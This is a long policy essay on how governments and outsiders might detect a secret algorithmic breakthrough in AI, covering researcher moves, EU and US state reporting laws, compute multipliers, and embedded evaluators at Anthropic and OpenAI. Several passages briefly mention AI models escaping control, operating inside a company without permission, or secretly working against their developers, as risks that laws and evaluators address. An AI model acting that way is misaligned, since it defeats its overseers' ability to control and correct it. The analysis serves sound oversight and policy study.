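A single move is weak evidence of a breakthrough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 500 senior AI researchers change employers every year, and a breakthrough happens once a decade and causes five moves. Over ten years, only 5 of the 5,000 moves would result from a breakthrough. An analyst might recognise four of them but also wrongly flag 5% of the others, or about 250 moves.

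Now suppose the analyst looks only for groups of at least three specialists in one method who join the same employer. Assume that two such groups a year move for ordinary reasons, and that half of all breakthroughs cause a group move. Assume also that the group stops publishing after 80% of the moves caused by a breakthrough and 20% of the ordinary ones.

| What the analyst investigates | False alarms per decade | Correct alarms per decade | Share of alarms that are correct |
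|---|---|---|---|
| Every senior move | 4,995 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Individual moves that look suspicious | 250 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Group moves | 20 | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Group moves followed by silence | 4 | 0.4 | 9% |

Even the best of these signs would miss most breakthroughs, and ten out of eleven of its alarms would be false, but it would require an investigation only about once every two years.

Even when specialists do move as a group, the move can be a misleading sign of a breakthrough. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had worked together on using transformers for images, moved from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in late 2024 and then to Meta in mid-2025. Nothing public suggests that a secret result caused either move.

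If several researchers joined the same company, their move would be stronger evidence of a breakthrough if they came from different employers and accepted lower pay, because friendship and money would then be less likely explanations. The evidence would be stronger still if the company soon began hiring engineers who had worked on very large training runs, which could mean it was ready to scale up an idea it had tested.

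### Who could see the pattern in time

Rivals and investors usually have the best view of these signs, because companies learn where their staff are going and investors can ask to see results before they pay. Within months of AlexNet's victory in 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and his two co-authors auctioned their three-person company, which had no product. Google won with a bid of $44 million and announced the purchase in March 2013, but the public learned the price only in 2021. The auction gave bidders strong evidence of what large companies thought the method was worth, at a time when most governments were ignoring it.

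Governments hold some useful records, including visa applications that name a foreign researcher's new employer. These records rarely show what the researcher knows, and an agency may need legal authority to use them to track researchers' moves.

A company can easily make the pattern harder to see. SSI reportedly discouraged its staff from mentioning it on LinkedIn. Other companies could keep employees' names off papers or hire through a subsidiary. The pattern is also fairly easy to fake, since a start-up that wants investors can hire a well-known specialist and let rumours spread. A large investment costs more to fake, but an investor that also supplies the company gets some of the money back as sales.

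Interviewing a group of researchers is the most direct way to find out why they moved. A government institute could do this within days of noticing the move, but confidentiality agreements may prevent the researchers from describing their work.

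## What the law makes developers report

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to report an algorithmic breakthrough as such. Most reporting duties begin when a model's training compute passes a threshold, and the reports mainly concern risks. European law also has a capability test, which should cover a very efficient model once its developer puts it on the market. A company that used such a model only internally could probably keep it secret.

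| Law | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |

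### The European threshold and the capability test behind it

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model falls in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, and that a training run of this size cost tens of millions of euros. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^23 FLOP would cost a few hundred thousand euros.

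Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the test, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so the notice can arrive before training ends. If a company applied a new method to a run of 10^26 FLOP, the notice would give the Commission good lead time. But the developer has to show only that the model meets the test, so the notice would look much like one for an ordinary run of that size.

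The duty to notify also extends below the threshold, because it depends on whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them. Read literally, the Act would require a developer to notify the Commission if it released a frontier-level model in Europe after training it with 10^23 FLOP. But the Act names no test score that settles whether a model matches the frontier, so a reluctant developer could point to whichever benchmark showed its model falling short. Similarly, developers above the threshold may contest the classification by showing that their model's capabilities do not justify it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

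The EU's way of counting compute makes distillation less useful for staying under the threshold. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data in a model's total. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs may therefore have an official total much higher than the compute used in its own training run.

### What the Commission could learn about a method

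The best legal record of a new method would be the technical documentation that Article 53 requires for general-purpose models on the EU market. Under Annex XI, this must include the model's architecture, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the compute used and test results. An official could compare test scores with compute, much as Epoch AI does with public data, and then look up which method explained an unusual result.

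Developers keep this file themselves, but the Commission can demand it, along with any further information it needs to check compliance. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, officials need a reason to ask for the file, and without one, people outside the company might never read it.

The Act's scientific panel could supply that reason. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 independent experts whose tasks include warning the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the developer, and the panel may add information it has gathered. Springlex's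 *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a copy of the panel's procedural rules, requires a simple majority of the members to issue an alert, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

The panel could support an alert with an unexplained jump on a learning test or a small training run that other researchers had replicated. However, it has to identify a particular model, so it could not use an alert to report that several companies had stopped publishing on the same topic.

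The Commission can designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP, either after an alert or on its own initiative. Under Annex XIII, it must consider benchmark results, the ability to learn new tasks and the number of users, as well as compute and model size. This is probably the strongest power in these laws for dealing with an efficient model, provided the Commission knows the model exists.

Article 90 does not require the panel to publish its alerts, so outsiders may not find out when it issues one. A designation should be easier to spot, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. Both powers are new, since Article 90 began to apply in August 2026.

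Article 51(3) also requires the Commission to change the threshold when developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" make this necessary. On 27 July 2026, the official text still gave the threshold as 10^25. A change would be slow because the European Parliament and the Council of member governments have at least three months to object. The Commission might also raise the threshold instead of lowering it. If the aim is to single out the most advanced models and leading companies keep using more compute, a higher threshold could look more accurate while leaving more efficient models outside the presumption.

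### What three American states require

The laws of California, New York and Illinois share much of their wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that together they amount to a national standard because leading developers operate in all three states. Each law covers "frontier models", defined as general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whatever their capabilities. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that New York's original version also required compute costs above $100 million, which would have made it even easier for an efficient model to fall outside the law.

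The table combines the duties in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (an archived copy of the California law), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| What the developer reports | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model, with summaries of risk assessments | The public | At or before release |
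| Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | A state office, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | A state office | Within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| Ownership and contact details | A state office | Every two years in New York, every year in Illinois |
| Independent audit of compliance | The public, with redactions | Every year in Illinois, from 2028 |

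None of these items requires the developer to state its training compute, describe its method or report a compute-equivalent gain. The basic facts about a new model include its release date, languages and intended uses.

The reports on internal use are the most relevant, because a company may use a model for months before anyone outside sees it. They cover only catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without human oversight, or escaping control. A developer could honestly conclude that a new training method creates no such risk and leave it out of the report. A summary that did mention the method might still arrive three months after the assessment.

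Most of these duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Safe Superintelligence had raised billions of dollars without releasing a product, so it would probably fall outside this group even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. It would then have to report safety incidents and publish basic facts when it released the model, but would not have to report risks from internal use to a state.

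The laws count compute from earlier stages of training. Suppose a developer takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and improves it with a new method that uses only 10^23 more FLOP. The improved model is still a frontier model because the total includes the original run. If the developer uses the same method to train a new model from scratch, the compute from the original run does not count.

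Audits may not reveal a breakthrough either. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of these developers. The auditors can read unredacted documents, but their job is to check compliance with safety and disclosure rules. They would have no particular reason to ask why a model needed so little compute.

An emergency agency may not recognise the importance of a technical detail in a report, so it matters whether the report can be shared. New York's office may pass summaries of internal-use risks to other government bodies. California's corresponding clause covers incidents and employees' reports but does not mention those summaries. The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and the other two states can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations.

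### Protection for whistleblowers

California's law protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people within the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A scientist who invented a training method would usually not qualify, and a hundredfold gain in efficiency would not by itself be such a danger or a violation.

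The whistleblower section of California's law extends below the compute threshold. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, so a safety employee at a frontier developer could report a danger from a model trained with 10^23 FLOP. The whistleblower clause in Illinois's engrossed bill, an earlier version of the law, uses a definition that covers only models above 10^26 FLOP. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, existing whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, but that is little help if keeping the breakthrough secret is legal.

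### Federal rules in the United States

From October 2023 to January 2025, an executive order by President Biden required companies to tell the federal government about training runs that used more than 10^26 FLOP of compute. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, described the states as leading because there was still no federal legislation at the end of March 2026.

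The state laws may not last in their present form. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a White House executive order aimed to curb such laws and that the Justice Department might challenge New York's. Pozza, Scott and White note that the administration wants a single federal law instead of differing state rules. A federal law could cover more models than the state laws do, or it could drop the required reports on internal use without replacing them.

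### A frontier-level model trained with 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a company trains a language model from scratch with 10^23 FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in about a month. The model matches the best available systems, and the company uses it only to help its own researchers. Its reporting duties depend partly on whether it is a start-up with no other large model or an established developer that already has models above 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue. The table treats the New York and Illinois laws as already in effect.

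| Law | Must a start-up report the model? | Must an established developer report the model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, while use stays internal | Probably not, while use stays internal |
| California | No | No, but safety staff may report a catastrophic danger |
| New York | No | No |
| Illinois | No | No |
| US federal law | No, as of March 2026 | No, as of March 2026 |

It is unclear whether the EU AI Act makes developers report models they haven't released, because the Act deals mainly with models on the market. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to models used for purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, but systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties.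 The Commission could rely on that exception against a company that used a frontier-level model for years without releasing it, but the company would have a good argument that the Act did not apply.

According to a briefing by Tech Jack Solutions, a language model counts as general-purpose in the EU if its training run used more than 10^23 FLOP. The model in the example used exactly that amount, so its developer could also argue that it was not a general-purpose model.

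The established developer still has to send the American states regular reports on internal use, but those cover only its larger models, so it could legally leave out its most important new system. The three state laws also would not require an incident report if the 10^23 model escaped control and someone died, although California and Illinois encourage developers to file one.

If the model were released in Europe, the capability test and the documentation duty would apply. Training a larger version might not create a duty to report, because a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, 900 times as much compute as the original, would still be below the American thresholds.

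### Other ways to trigger a report

Lowering every threshold to 10^23 FLOP would cover the example, but it would also cover many ordinary models, and after another hundredfold gain in efficiency, capable models would fall below the new threshold too. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute works best as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Some other trigger is needed for the models this filter misses.

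A capability trigger would require developers to report a model that reaches a set standard, however much compute it used. The EU already has such a trigger for models on the market, so its lawmakers could extend it to internal use and specify the tests. But a developer learns a model's capabilities only after training it, and outsiders cannot test a secret model. A company might also avoid running the tests. A workable rule would have to require testing once employees began to rely on the model for important work.

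California's review of its definitions is likely to favour compute for similar reasons. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of "frontier model". It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute test does well on the first two criteria, while a capability test does badly on all three when a model is secret, although the department could recommend using both. The legislature would have to change the law for any recommended update to take effect.

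In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, with triggers such as a company's spending on AI research and development. Under such a rule, an established developer's powerful models would be covered even if their training runs were small. A spending test would also be more likely than a revenue test to cover a well-funded company with no product. But the small group that Byrnes describes might spend too little to qualify.

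The most direct option is to require developers to report large efficiency gains. The rule could cover, for example, any improvement that reached a compute-equivalent gain of 10× within three months. Ordinary progress at 6× a year produces a gain of about 1.6× in that time, and even the high estimate of 60× a year produces only about 2.8×. The developer would file the report after the small experiment and before using the method in a run above, say, 10^24 FLOP.

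New York might be able to add such a rule without new legislation, because its law allows the responsible office to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this rulemaking authority as broad. A developer could still challenge the rule in court by arguing that efficiency has too little to do with safety.

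### Objections to reporting efficiency gains

The hardest problem is defining which gains must be reported. A method like InstructGPT can bring a huge gain on one task and none on others, so a rule that accepted any benchmark would produce constant reports. The regulator could instead choose a fixed set of varied tests. It could also require results at several model sizes, because a 10× rule based on the smallest models alone would have missed the transformer.

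Poorly tuned comparisons would still cause false alarms. If five companies each tested 200 methods a year, and 1% wrongly appeared to give a tenfold gain, the regulator would receive ten false reports a year. A small technical team could investigate them, especially if developers had to repeat the result before filing.

Developers would also object that the reports could expose trade secrets, but existing laws offer precedents for protecting them. The states let companies redact trade secrets from published documents but require them to keep the originals for five years. Illinois lets a company restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to read sensitive material on its premises. A report on an efficiency gain could give only its size, the tests and the compute used, and officials could inspect the method if they needed to.

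Redaction would not remove the danger of leaks, because a rival who learned that someone had found a hundredfold gain would know the search was worthwhile, even without any details of the method. A government file of such reports would attract foreign spies. All three states exempt their confidential reports from public-records requests, but the exemption does not protect the reports from hackers. A national body with experience of classified work would be a safer recipient than a state emergency agency. If no such body exists, the risk of leaks is a good reason to keep the reports very short.

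Cost is a weaker objection, at least for large companies. Training one model by the old method and one by the new, each with 10^21 FLOP, would take about 1,400 H100-hours in total, or a little over $4,000 at the price Karpathy paid. Preparing and protecting the reports would cost more, but a developer about to spend millions of dollars on a new method has good reason to make the comparison anyway.

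## What developers measure internally and who may check it

If a rule required developers to report large efficiency gains, many of them would already have the number. Before a company uses a new method in a large training run, its researchers compare it with the current method in smaller runs and work out the compute-equivalent gain, often called a compute multiplier. This figure is the most direct sign of an algorithmic breakthrough, and a company can have it months before releasing anything.

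Companies rarely publish their multipliers. The internal figures that Anthropic and OpenAI released in 2026 mostly show how much research work AI systems do. METR has seen detailed data on how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Other outside evaluators mainly study how models behave.

### How a developer measures a compute multiplier

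A typical comparison has four steps:

1. Train models with the current method at several scales, such as 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, and fit a curve of loss against compute.
2. Train models with the new method at the same scales, tuning its settings just as carefully.
3. Use the curve to work out the multiplier for each new model.
4. If the multiplier holds or grows with scale, confirm it in a larger run and adopt the method. The improved method then becomes the baseline for the next comparison.

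The differences in loss are small. If the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a method with a multiplier of 2 lowers that part by only 3.4%, and one with a multiplier of 10 lowers it by 11%. A 1% error in measuring that part would then change the estimated multiplier by a factor of about 1.2.

An error of that size can hide an ordinary improvement or look like one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that companies often find multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Ten 1.2× improvements would multiply to about 6×, which is a normal year's progress by Ho and colleagues' central estimate. A single 10× multiplier should be easy to distinguish from noise.

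Testing many methods also produces lucky results. If a company tries 200 useless methods and its measurements typically vary by 1%, about five will look at least 2% better by chance, and a 2% improvement corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.5×. Repeating the promising runs removes most of these false alarms. Comparing the whole training recipe with last year's shows whether the separate gains add up.

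The company learns the result long before the public does. A run of 10^21 FLOP takes 100 H100s about seven hours, while training, testing and releasing a leading model can take many months. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in November. Anthropic must have chosen the methods for the model that finished in July before that.

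### What GovAI and CSET would track

Two reports from early 2026 propose ways to track the automation of AI research from inside companies. Some of their indicators could also change after an algorithmic breakthrough. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, suggests tracking how companies spend money, compute and researchers' time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 and warns that faster research could widen the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one.

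| Indicator | How a breakthrough might change it | Other causes of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share, the part of research spending that goes to compute and other capital instead of staff | Rises as the company scales up the method | Dearer chips, or AI agents doing work that staff once did |
| Compute distribution | Moves from small experiments to a few large runs | A planned product launch |
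| Researchers' time | Moves towards scaling up one method | AI agents taking over routine coding |
| Gap between internal and released models | Widens suddenly | Longer safety testing or a delayed release |

All four indicators can change for ordinary reasons and would produce false alarms, so Chan and colleagues recommend using several together. They consider headcount, compute distribution and capital share relatively easy for companies to track, and think outsiders could estimate the first two from public sources. A record of multipliers would be more useful for finding a breakthrough than any of the four indicators.

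The workshop's participants fell roughly into two groups over where research is heading. One expected rapid progress towards full automation, and the other expected progress to slow much earlier. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because the groups made different assumptions about how AI research works.

Suppose AI agents write nearly all of a company's code but its models improve no faster than before. The first group could say that progress will jump once AI can also do the remaining work, while the second could say that the remaining work was always the limit. If progress then doubled, the first group would see the start of a feedback loop, and the second would see a temporary gain from easy improvements.

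A multiplier leaves less room for this because both sides can agree in advance on what evidence they would accept. For example, they might accept a tenfold gain at three scales if an independent team reproduced it. They could still disagree about what the gain meant for the future.

### What Anthropic published

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which rates how much of the company's research and engineering its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

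Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the company's caveats, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work. The index also gives no special weight to important ideas, so it would hardly change if a researcher found a hundredfold efficiency gain without Claude's help.

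The company has a separate test of whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. That version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might exceed 2.

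METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so a strict cut-off at 2 gives the company a lot of room to decide which side it is on. Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra said in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for a "dramatic acceleration".

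### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of compute a day at public prices.

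The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown significantly since tracking began in January 2025, which could explain part of the increase. Humans still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these figures suggest, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

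Data centres reveal little about the research done in them. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for safety reasons, and the chips allocated to them fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Total allocation in the workloads that OpenAI analysed therefore fell by only about 2%, which an outsider monitoring the power supply would probably not have noticed.

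Late in the year, OpenAI released something closer to an efficiency measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of its models before post-training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code that it keeps out of training.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematical results about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further major capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

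A falling loss does not show whether the cause was a better method or more compute. OpenAI credits the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, but does not say how much came from research. An official who had each model's training compute as well as its loss could calculate the multipliers.

Microsoft has shown that companies can make such comparisons. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same text as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819, about the same as OpenAI's model. If Microsoft had used five times as much compute as OpenAI to reach that loss, OpenAI's method would have a multiplier of about 5 relative to Microsoft's.

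Most comparisons would be harder. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so the loss can rise even if the model is no worse. OpenAI appears to have changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the graph may not correct for this. He also cites Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Most importantly, loss measured before post-training does not reflect later improvements. On this measure, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

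### Automation without a breakthrough

High automation figures are weak evidence of an algorithmic breakthrough, because AI agents can write code, monitor runs and fix bugs while researchers keep using familiar methods. Automation should make discoveries more likely by making experiments easier to run, but the number of experiments doesn't show whether anyone has made a discovery.

Large gains on individual tasks also tend to produce smaller gains in the overall pace of research. Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be right. If 55% of the work became 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would take half the time. However, the figure of 12 is doubtful because it came from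 informal polls and interviews.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic as of October 2026, though it considers this very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. OpenAI attributes less of its own recent improvement to automation, but it measured loss, while METR relied mainly on benchmark scores.

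Faster progress may still come partly from better methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, said compute efficiency seemed to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, a gain of 6× a year would become 36× a year. The extra sixfold gain could come from one important idea or from ten improvements of 1.2× each. Only the company's record of separate experiments could show which it was.

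### What METR saw

METR's access has grown quickly. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received private information about how the companies used them. The report examined whether AI agents could operate inside a company without permission, rather than efficiency, but METR did learn some facts about architecture. Its *Progress Report* (2026) notes that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

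That month, METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied on a staff survey about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also objected that research could accelerate a great deal before AI fully automated it. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

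The most relevant investigation was METR's, which ran at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much the same data that anyone looking for a breakthrough would want: pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, the compute used in each area of training, and the company's forecasts for future models.

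METR's central estimate was twice the earlier pace, but it said that 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public received much less than METR did. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing the causes of the speedup would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap".

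This is a reasonable argument against publishing a method, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Nathan Calvin, who follows AI policy closely, suspects that the full report contains Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's loss figures. He argues that such numbers can't be too sensitive to release, because OpenAI published its own.

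### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access at Anthropic, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same at his company. By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

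Excluding architecture leaves a serious gap for anyone looking for an algorithmic breakthrough. The transformer was a new architecture, and if a developer made a similar discovery, METR's embedded staff might see the resulting high scores without being allowed to examine their cause.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the task, these organisations may receive partly trained models, source code and training data, which could reveal a new method. But their assignments concern other things. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, METR will examine misbehaviour in one large reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

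In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, and evaluators can't read the company's Slack or speak freely to all staff. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things.

| Outside review | Training methods | Efficiency data |
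|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, four companies | Some facts about architecture | Not part of the stated purpose |
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | Metrics for each type of training | Yes, but with heavy public redactions |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Architecture excluded | Not specified |
| OpenAI's four evaluators | Code and training data if the task requires them | Not part of the stated assignments |

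METR's study at Anthropic is therefore the main known case in which outsiders examined efficiency data in depth. Anthropic has not publicly committed to giving METR the same data every few months, and no other company has publicly committed to allowing a similar study.

### Reporting to governments in confidence

Confidential reports could solve part of this problem. A company could give an official its multipliers, losses and training compute while they were still new, without showing them to rivals. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting for several of the paper's indicators, including compute distribution and capital share, possibly as industry-wide totals.

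Industry-wide figures would protect companies, but they could hide a breakthrough at a single company. Suppose four companies improve their efficiency sixfold in a year and a fifth improves it a hundredfold. The geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is about tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess for an ordinary year. Officials would need at least the largest single gain as well as the average, but rivals that learned the largest gain could probably guess which company had achieved it.

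Reports of loss and compute could leak, but they reveal much less than source code. OpenAI released its loss figures even though they help competitors judge its position. Companies would probably also accept confidential reports more readily than published findings from evaluators.

Capture is harder to prevent. An evaluator may soften its conclusions to keep a client or its access to a company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

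METR accepts no payment for its work, but it depends on companies for access and has received free use of their models. Its criticisms of Anthropic's survey and its public account of the redactions suggest that it has kept its independence so far. Other evaluators may find it harder to stay independent, especially while companies decide who gets access. A government could reduce the pressure by choosing and paying the evaluators and giving them a legal right to the data.

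Evaluators also need to check that the numbers are right. A company that wanted to avoid attention could test a new method on text where it helps little, or leave its best experiments out of the report. An evaluator could rerun a few comparisons chosen at random. The cost would be trivial for a company about to use the method in a run of 10^26 FLOP.

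## Who would have seen the rise of reasoning models, and when

Insiders usually know about a new method before the public does, and for reasoning models there is enough of a public record to estimate how long before. Reasoning models are language models that developers train with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024.

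OpenAI's researchers seem to have had promising results by November 2023, about ten months before the release of o1. Even earlier, published papers had hinted at the method but gave little indication of how well it would work. Compute tracking showed almost nothing until DeepSeek published its own figures in December 2024. This is only one case, and knowing which rumours came true makes the early hints look clearer than they were.

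### Training a model to reason

OpenAI never published o1's training method, but DeepSeek described how it trained its rival model, R1. The core of the method has four steps:

1. Take a pretrained language model and collect problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions.
2. Have the model write several attempts at each problem. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give 16 attempts for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1.
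3. Give each attempt a reward r, such as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and compare it with the other attempts: advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, then repeat.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

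### The timeline

| Date | What outsiders could see | Reasonable conclusion then | What compute tracking showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to mid-2023 | Papers on written reasoning | A promising idea of unknown value | Nothing |
| November 2023 | Press reports on Q* | OpenAI may have an unpublished result | Nothing |
| July 2024 | Press reports on Strawberry | The project exists and is close to a product | Nothing |
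| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | A large gain in mathematics and programming | Nothing, as OpenAI gave no training compute |
| 20 December 2024 | o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 | The method is improving quickly | Heavy inference compute, but no training figure |
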